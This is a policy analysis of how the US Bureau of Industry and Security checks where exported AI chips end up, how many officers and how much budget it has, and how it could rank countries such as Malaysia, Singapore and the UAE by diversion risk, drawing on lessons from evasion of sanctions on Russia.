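The Commerce Department's inspector general explains that end-use checks include pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications. In a pre-licence check, an officer finds out whether the buyer exists and could plausibly use the goods. In a post-shipment verification, which may be the first visit, an officer checks whether the goods are there after delivery.

BIS chooses a company to check because of a licence application, a tip or something odd in its trade records. An officer contacts the company and, where necessary, the host government. In China, commerce ministry officials arrange the visit and accompany the officer. At a data centre, the officer would ask to see the servers, compare their serial numbers with the supplier's records, and ask staff what the machines are for. The officer then reports whether the company passed, failed or left questions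 unanswered.

The officer is a diplomat with no power to search, so a visit requires the company's invitation and at least its government's tolerance. A refusal can count against the company when it next tries to buy American goods. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026), a House Democrat's proposal to expand the programme, warns that a failed or inconclusive check can also put a company on a watch list wrongly.

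On-site checks are better at detecting missing servers than at identifying remote customers, because an officer can't see who is renting a rack. To find out, the officer would need the operator's contracts, billing records and usage logs. The records of customer checks that suppliers must now keep would help, unless the named customer was renting on someone else's behalf.

Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, point out that cloud companies already measure usage in order to bill for it. An honest operator could therefore produce good records. Tang and Tran also describe how a customer could split its work among many small rentals. With ten unconnected providers, each would need to supply only:

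12,000,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 76 H100s

That is about ten servers. To catch this, companies would have to monitor many universities and start-ups and compare customers, payment details and access times. A host government with strict privacy laws might let an American officer count servers but refuse access to the logs.

### The officers BIS has abroad

Kamlager-Dove's proposal counts 11 export control officers abroad in 2025 and more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. If the number of officers was the same in both years:

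1,400 ÷ 11 ≈ 127 checks per officer

60 ÷ 11 ≈ 5.5 countries per officer

This is more than one check every two working days. BIS also sends agents from the United States on inspection trips, so the average for resident officers may be lower. These officers also meet foreign officials, advise embassies, talk to companies and look for suspicious buyers.

BIS doesn't appear to publish how many checks concern AI chips. Kurland said the overwhelming majority in 2023 dealt with Russian and Iranian evasion through third countries and with exports that reached China directly or indirectly. Some of those exports to China may have been chips, but he gave no figure.

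The posts reflect those priorities. BIS descriptions from 2023 and 2024 place officers in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt and Helsinki. Istanbul and Helsinki are well placed to monitor trade with Russia. Of the five countries that BIS named in November 2026, only Singapore was on the list. Public accounts from that period describe one officer there covering Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam. Brazil had no resident officer either. BIS built this network for other problems, though it may have opened posts since then.

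Malaysia alone could occupy the officer in Singapore. It has 117 approved data-centre projects. Once all were running, visiting each one annually would take up 92 per cent of an average officer's checks, and quarterly visits would need almost four officers. Many of those sites will have few or no AI chips, and BIS could skip them if Malaysia shared its planned declarations of chip imports. Good records from a host government can therefore save BIS more time than an extra officer would.

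#### The requests for more

Sources differ on how many officers BIS has. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler wanted to increase the number from 12 to 30. In February 2026, Kamlager-Dove still referred to only 11 in *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*. But Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the fiscal 2027 request would raise the number from 25 to more than 65. The 25 probably includes funded posts that BIS had not yet filled.

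The fiscal 2026 request set aside $19.5 million for overseas enforcement. If that covered 30 officers, each would cost about:

$19,452,000 ÷ 30 ≈ $650,000 a year

That is roughly a fifth of the price of one GB200 rack in the INF Tech deal. Even with the cost of housing and security in expensive cities, adding officers would be a cheap way to monitor billions of dollars' worth of chips.

BIS requested $303 million for fiscal 2026, received $235 million from Congress, and then requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The new request includes 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad. At the current rate of 127 checks per officer a year, the 40 officers could add about 5,000 checks annually, though new officers need training and time to learn their territory.

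Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Recent figures support his claim. According to Peters, export enforcement brought in $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal 2025, more than three times its $87 million cost.

But income from fines is a bad guide to where officers should work. Cadence's $95 million penalty alone was nearly half of that year's total. Officers bring in no money when they persuade Thai customs to stop a shipment or confirm that every server is where it should be. If BIS ranked posts by the fines they produced, it would keep its staff near large American companies.

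Even with more money, BIS will have to decide where to post officers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) recommended that the Commerce Department improve its workforce planning and information sharing. Kamlager-Dove's proposal would require at least 30 officers, covering every region of the world. That may appeal to members of Congress with different concerns, but posting officers for the sake of coverage would leave fewer for Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants more officers because smugglers often work through countries with limited enforcement capacity. It also calls for better computer systems at BIS, which would help analysts choose which sites officers should visit.

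### The limits of American leverage

The administration argues that strict enforcement is compatible with controlled sales. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that penalties before the Trump administration were "anemic" and that officials had been "rubber-stamping" licences. He has also argued that controlled H200 sales to China help the American technology industry. The November rule also has support in Congress, where John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called it "an important step" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

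*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, is much more sceptical. It argues that chips are a weaker chokepoint than Washington assumes, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power and smugglers supply some of what they still need. It adds that American policy has been too erratic for partners to plan around, which pushes them towards "sovereign" AI systems that Washington cannot switch off.

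The first argument is limited because a Chinese company that learns to train models more efficiently can usually do even better with more chips, and buyers would not pay smugglers' prices if chips had stopped mattering. Chatham House also recommended limits on computing power and checks on cloud customers, and BIS adopted similar measures seven months later. However, Chatham House warned that such controls would leave gaps if countries adopted them separately, and BIS acted alone.

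The argument about consistency is stronger. *A Year To Prepare* (Edwards 2025) describes how the White House agreed to suspend BIS's 2025 rule on companies half-owned by listed ones only a month after BIS announced it. If Japan had adopted a matching rule in that month, it would have been enforcing the rule alone within weeks.

American companies have also had trouble keeping up with the rules. BIS took a year to clarify which licence requirements had survived its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). A foreign official who must explain these rules to local data centres, and perhaps defend them in parliament, has good reason to wait for the next change before acting.

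Park (2026), an MIT researcher, argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that Washington should acknowledge and offset the uneven losses that its controls impose on allied economies. He cites Japan's 2023 restrictions on chipmaking equipment as proof that persuasion can work, but notes that some Japanese politicians and companies feared losing Chinese customers. Offsetting such losses could be very expensive. The $9 billion of ASML sales that the MATCH Act might put at risk is 20 times BIS's budget request for 2027, so compensation would have to come through trade concessions or purchases. Washington could also make cooperation easier without spending anything by keeping its rules stable for a few years.

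Partners have few alternatives to American chips for now. Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimated that China could buy nearly a million H200s under the January 2026 policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips its factories were expected to make that year. While China is that short of chips, it has few to spare for export. Washington's threat to withhold hardware should therefore remain powerful in Southeast Asia for several years, but it will weaken as Chinese production grows.

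Beijing can also use export controls to discourage other countries from cooperating with Washington. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, following the logic of the American foreign direct product rule. It suspended the requirements in the same truce that paused the American ownership rule. A country such as Thailand could face both governments' export rules, and it trades too much with China to ignore Beijing's.

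Selling and policing chips can also conflict inside the U.S. government. The Commerce Department runs both the exports programme and BIS. Washington also collects a 25 per cent tariff on H200s bound for China. If China bought a million of them at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the revenue would be:

1,000,000 × $30,000 × 25% = $7.5 billion

That is about 32 times BIS's 2026 budget. Actual sales may be far smaller, because Beijing has reportedly approved imports selectively and told some buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well. But every large sale adds to the inspection workload. If each visit covered 1,000 chips, inspecting a million H200s once would take 1,000 visits, equal to about 70 per cent of the end-use checks BIS made worldwide in 2024.

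## A worked ranking and the ways rankings fail

If BIS inspected a million H200s in China, it would have few checks left for Kuala Lumpur or Dubai. To choose between places, officials need an estimate of how many diverted chips a given effort would stop. A simple formula is:

priority = chips exposed × chance of diversion × share that cooperation would prevent ÷ cost

Exposed chips are those that are in a country, or pass through it, and could be diverted. The chance of diversion is the fraction of those chips that would be diverted if nothing changed, and the next term is how much of that loss the country's government could prevent by cooperating. Cost can be measured in officers, money or concessions, as long as officials use the same measure for every country.

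Take two invented countries:

Country A: 100,000 chips × 5% diverted = 5,000, of which cooperation stops a tenth = 500

Country B: 20,000 chips × 20% diverted = 4,000, of which cooperation stops half = 2,000

If cooperation costs the same in both countries, Country B ranks first, even though Country A loses 1,000 more chips. Country A would rank first only if its cooperation cost less than a quarter as much as Country B's.

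Because the formula multiplies the three figures for each country, it also multiplies their errors. If each figure could be double or half its true value, Country A's 500 could really be 4,000 and Country B's 2,000 could be 250. The formula is therefore reliable only for ranking countries whose results are far apart.

Country B's higher ranking also doesn't mean that every officer should go there. Suppose the first officer there would stop 1,200 chips, a second 500 more and a third 300 more, while the first officer in Country A would stop 350. The third officer should then go to Country A.

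### Five jurisdictions on a simple scale

Nobody has published the numbers needed to apply the formula to real countries, so the tables below use **illustrative scores** from 1 (low) to 3 (high). A 3 counts as three times a 1, although the real differences may be far larger. Japan represents the hosts that BIS left off its list of five.

For physical smuggling, the exposed chips include those in transit:

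| Jurisdiction | Chips exposed | Chance of diversion | Preventable share | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 3: most of the region's working AI capacity | 3: repeated seizures, and the Shanghai rack's first buyer | 2: export permits, but no list of importers | 2: many sites to visit | 9 |
| Singapore | 1: few chips enter | 2: charges over servers meant for someone else | 3: police can prosecute false end-user statements | 1: the government offers to facilitate checks | 6 |
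| Taiwan | 3: assembles most AI servers | 1: some indictments, but a huge legitimate trade | 2: makers can trace servers, but Taiwan has little power once they leave | 1: relies on American support | 6 |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 2: large licensed purchases | 1: most chips are in a few sites that are easy to count | 2: customs could check Dubai's free zones | 1: BIS has an officer there | 4 |
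| Japan | 2: some large data centres | 1: little evidence of chips leaving | 1: little left to prevent | 1: close ally | 2 |

For remote rental, only installed chips count, and "diversion" means that restricted companies use more than 12,000,000 TPP without a licence:

| Jurisdiction | Chips exposed | Chance of diversion | Preventable share | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2: large licensed purchases | 2: a fraction of one site would cross the threshold | 3: a few operators control most of the chips | 1: G42's approval is due for renewal in April 2027 | 12 |
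| Singapore | 1: few chips installed | 2: a local company planned to serve ByteDance | 3: the government says it tracks how data centres use chips | 1: talks with BIS have begun | 6 |
| Japan | 2: some large data centres | 2: Tencent's reported use of the Osaka site | 2: officials could question operators, but export law does not cover rental | 2: may need new legal powers | 4 |
| Malaysia | 3: most of the region's working AI capacity | 3: perhaps half of data-centre capacity serves Chinese customers | 1: no law on remote use yet | 3: a ban could damage trade with China | 3 |
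| Taiwan | 1: most servers leave | 1: no prominent case | 1: permits cover exports, not rental | 1: relies on American support | 1 |

Malaysia falls from first place to fourth, and the UAE rises from fourth to first. Malaysian customs officers can already open shipments, but Parliament does not expect to receive the data-centre bill until 2027. If the bill made operators disclose their customers, Malaysia's preventable share might rise to 3 and the cost of its help might fall to 1, which would raise its priority to 27, more than twice the UAE's.

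Malaysia's low score for rental means that asking its government to deal with Chinese customers there would achieve little for now. The score isn't a reason for Washington to ignore those customers, since BIS can still demand that server makers hand over the customer checks they have to collect from Malaysian data centres.

Small changes in the scores can reorder both tables. If Malaysia's chance of smuggling were scored 2, Malaysia would tie with Singapore and Taiwan. If Abu Dhabi threatened to withdraw its American investments over new rental conditions, the score for the cost of its cooperation could rise to 3, and the UAE would drop into a tie with Japan.

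### What happened to goods bound for Russia

Since 2022, Western governments have tried to stop a different set of goods from reaching Russia through third countries. Their Common High Priority (CHP) list covers 50 types of products useful for making weapons, from microchips to ball bearings. Several of the transit countries also matter for enforcing AI chip controls.

#### India, Malaysia and Thailand

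The sharpest reversal in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* by Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), from the research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), is in Russia's imports from India. In an average month of 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of one category of CHP goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment, from India. Monthly purchases rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September.

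In July, the deputy U.S. Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, had reportedly warned Indian banks about handling payments for such trade. An executive order from December 2023 let Washington impose sanctions on foreign banks that did so. The fall from August to September was:

(137 − 7) ÷ 137 = 95%

If the warning caused the later fall in trade, one letter achieved more than years of customs work might have. But trade roughly doubled between June and August, even though the letter came midway through that period. Banks may have let existing orders finish, which would explain the delay, though monthly totals cannot confirm this. Risinger and colleagues also partly credit Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade.

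Malaysia's exports to Russia of mechanical and optical parts peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million in most months of 2025. Thailand's exports of CHP goods reached a record $32 million in February 2025. Thailand seems to have picked up Malaysia's trade, an example of what *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) calls the "balloon effect", in which enforcement in one place moves trade to another. But the Malaysian figure covers one category and the Thai figure covers the whole CHP list, so they may describe different goods. The available Thai figures also end in February 2025.

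#### Hong Kong's missing exports

Official statistics can show a trade flow falling while it is growing. Hong Kong's recorded exports of CHP goods to Russia have more than halved since the invasion, but KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) estimates from individual import transactions that the real volume may have roughly doubled.

The same correction changes how effective the controls appear to have been. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in a later edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, used exporting countries' records and found that Russia's total CHP imports had fallen by more than half for an extended period. With the transaction data, KSE found that imports in 2023 may have matched or exceeded their pre-war level before declining in 2024. Officials who ranked transit countries by published trade data would have thought Hong Kong was improving.

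Hong Kong is resilient partly because companies there are easy to replace. According to Vesti.bg's *Китайска компания за „умни секс играчки“ е доставяла микроелектроника на Русия*, the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO found at least 45 suppliers of microelectronics to Russia at one Hong Kong office. Of these, 14 were under sanctions or export controls and 31 were not. Trade can therefore escape enforcement by moving to another company at the same address, as well as to another country. NAKO wants governments to share a list of high-risk addresses, though it acknowledges that a shared address doesn't prove coordination.

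Woeroon, a Hong Kong company whose owner lives in Shenzhen, sent about $28 million of restricted European goods to Russia over two years. The Insider's *Гонконгская компания Woeroon за два года отправила в Россию подсанкционные товары* (2026) reports that Woeroon replaced its owner's earlier company, which came under restrictions in October 2024. The customs data ends in 2024, so Woeroon must have been trading well before the earlier company was restricted.

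The formula would probably have ranked India above Hong Kong in mid-2024, even if more goods were going through Hong Kong. Indian banks had a lot to lose from American sanctions, and the Indian government did not want them punished. Hong Kong is part of China and enforces only United Nations sanctions, so the U.S. government could expect very little help there.

#### Central Asia

*The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) showed that after March 2022, EU exports to Russia fell sharply while those to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose. Economists disagreed about how much this mattered. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* argues that the wider export boom in the region was far too large for local demand, though it calls its evidence circumstantial. Usov's *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia* describes the evasion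 as limited in scale. Both can be right, because a flow that is enormous relative to Kyrgyzstan's economy can still replace only a little of what Russia used to buy from Europe.

A later version of the paper by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov identifies a simpler trick. Exporters send goods through Russia to a neighbouring country, but the goods never arrive. The exporting country records a sale to Kazakhstan, for example, while Kazakh customs has no import to inspect, so pressing Kazakhstan to inspect more imports would not stop this. AI servers that smugglers redirect before they reach Malaysia would likewise appear in export records as sales to Malaysia.

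The EU restricted some exports to Kyrgyzstan in 2026, and Kyrgyzstan responded by halting the work of 50 companies. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, cites this as a success in 24 Канал's *"Шпарини" на мільйони*. He also says that European exports of computer-controlled machine tools have risen by 700 per cent to Uzbekistan and nearly 480 per cent to Kazakhstan. He measures those increases from the 2022 invasion, years before the EU acted against Kyrgyzstan, so they don't show that the restrictions diverted trade to those countries. Testing that would require monthly figures from just before and just after the restrictions.

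#### Turkey and the Emirates

Researchers have hardly any data series to examine for the UAE, because it does not report product-level trade to the UN database they use. The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline* reports that Emirati exports of electronic components to Russia have grown more than fifteenfold since the invasion. The starting point must have been low, since KSE earlier put the UAE's share of Russia's CHP imports at about 5 per cent in 2023.

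Some American goods still reached Russia through Turkey after its 2024 customs block. The Insider's *Turkey reexported rifle scopes for an FSB supplier* found that American micrometers reached a Russian drone factory through Turkey in 2025. The block would not have covered the Czech scopes in the headline because they were European goods. In September 2025, BIS was still blacklisting Turkish companies for supplying Russia, according to Mondaq's *BIS Announces Addition Of 32 Entities To The Entity List* (2025). These cases don't show what share of the trade the block stopped.

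Counting companies doesn't help much to rank jurisdictions either. In Russian trade data for 2024 and 2025, The Insider identified more than 6,000 foreign suppliers to sanctioned firms and the defence industry, including about 4,000 in China and Hong Kong, 300 in Turkey and 120 in the UAE. But Russian factories import their most expensive and precise Western equipment through Turkey, so one Turkish supplier may matter more than 50 sellers of ordinary components in Shenzhen.

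#### Prices as a check

Controls can hurt a buyer even when they don't stop the goods. A Bank of Finland study found that the price of export-controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sold elsewhere, The Moscow Times (2025) reports. With a fixed budget, a Russian factory could then buy:

1 ÷ 1.87 = 53% of what it bought before

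Analysts can use prices to work around poor trade data for AI chips as well. If a crackdown in Malaysia stops chips or makes smuggling harder, their price on China's grey market should rise. If smugglers switch to Thailand at little extra cost, the price should barely move. Analysts would have to allow for licensed H200 sales and better Chinese chips, both of which would push the price down.

#### How much of the trade would move

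Displacement belongs in the formula, because stopping a chip in Country B achieves nothing if the same buyer gets one through a neighbour. Suppose that 60 per cent of the trade stopped in Country B finds another route:

2,000 × (1 − 60%) = 800 chips

Country B still ranks above Country A as long as less than 75 percent of Country B's blocked trade moves elsewhere and none of Country A's does.

The right percentage depends on the goods. After the EU embargo and the price cap on Russian oil, Russia's seaborne crude exports to the countries that imposed them fell by about 91 per cent, but other buyers took enough to keep the total almost unchanged. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) assumes that only a minority of trade in specialised inputs can shift this way, although it has no direct estimate. AI servers are specialised, but a new smuggling route needs only another company and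 another airport, and freight is cheap compared with a $280,000 machine. I therefore expect more displacement than for most specialised goods. Diverted servers should be easier to trace than the ordinary components found in Russian drones, because each server has a serial number and there are few manufacturers.

Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, would press the largest supplier rather than pursue one transit country after another. They want the EU to use its roughly $560 billion of annual imports from China as leverage over Beijing. In the formula, China's very large role in supplying Russia could justify a very high cost. The argument applies poorly to AI chips because China is the destination and wants the chips for itself. Washington would be asking Beijing to stop its own companies from buying chips, rather than to give up a profitable side business as in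 the Russian case.

### How rankings go wrong

An official who used Nvidia's billing data to determine where chips are located would raise Singapore's score for exposed chips from 1 to 3 in the smuggling table. That would raise its priority from 6 to 18, twice Malaysia's. The mistake would become obvious when inspectors found invoices but not the server racks they expected, or when Singapore's electricity use proved far too low for the chips it supposedly had.

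Displacement is harder to spot. Server imports would fall in a listed country and soon rise in an unlisted one, while the grey-market price in China stayed about the same. To see this, BIS needs monthly import figures for places such as the Philippines and India from before 19 November 2026, and it should collect them now. But the figures will also reflect moves by honest companies. If Nvidia's reported pause keeps a Thai cloud company from getting servers, it may build in India instead, and India's imports will rise without any smuggling. Knowing who the buyers are would help BIS distinguish such moves from smuggling. An established company with a building and a power contract is much less worrying than a firm registered in December with a former Bangkok trader as its director.

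A ranking can also penalize governments for detecting smuggling. Malaysia's 3 for the chance of smuggling rests partly on its own customs seizures, so it could lower its score by inspecting fewer shipments. BIS should suspect this if seizures fell while the serial numbers of servers sold to Malaysian buyers kept appearing in China. Part of the problem is using one ranking both to allocate help and to set restrictions. A high priority in the formula is a reason to send a country officers and evidence, but if Washington uses the same score to decide who needs licences, the governments that could help most have a reason to appear less helpful.

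Scandals distort rankings by making one route seem much more important than the others. The Vanguard USA notes that BIS released the November rule days after Jensen Huang's resignation over Megaspeed, and WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* places the rule after reports linking restricted chips in China to Malaysia and Singapore. The timing doesn't prove that the scandal produced its country list. An earlier draft already covered Malaysia and Thailand, and Megaspeed doesn't explain Brazil's inclusion. A list driven by headlines would match the countries in recent news, omit places with similar evidence but less publicity, and keep countries long after the route had moved.

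WireScreen's findings show how a new headline could shift the scores. The company identified several Chinese firms claiming to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong, at least one of which said its chips came from Malaysia. Sellers exaggerate, so these claims don't prove that any chips were shipped. Before raising Malaysia's score, officials could try to get a server's serial number from one of the sellers and ask the manufacturer where that server went. They could also publish dated scores with a reason for each change, so outsiders could see whether Malaysia's score rose because of the serial number or the headline.
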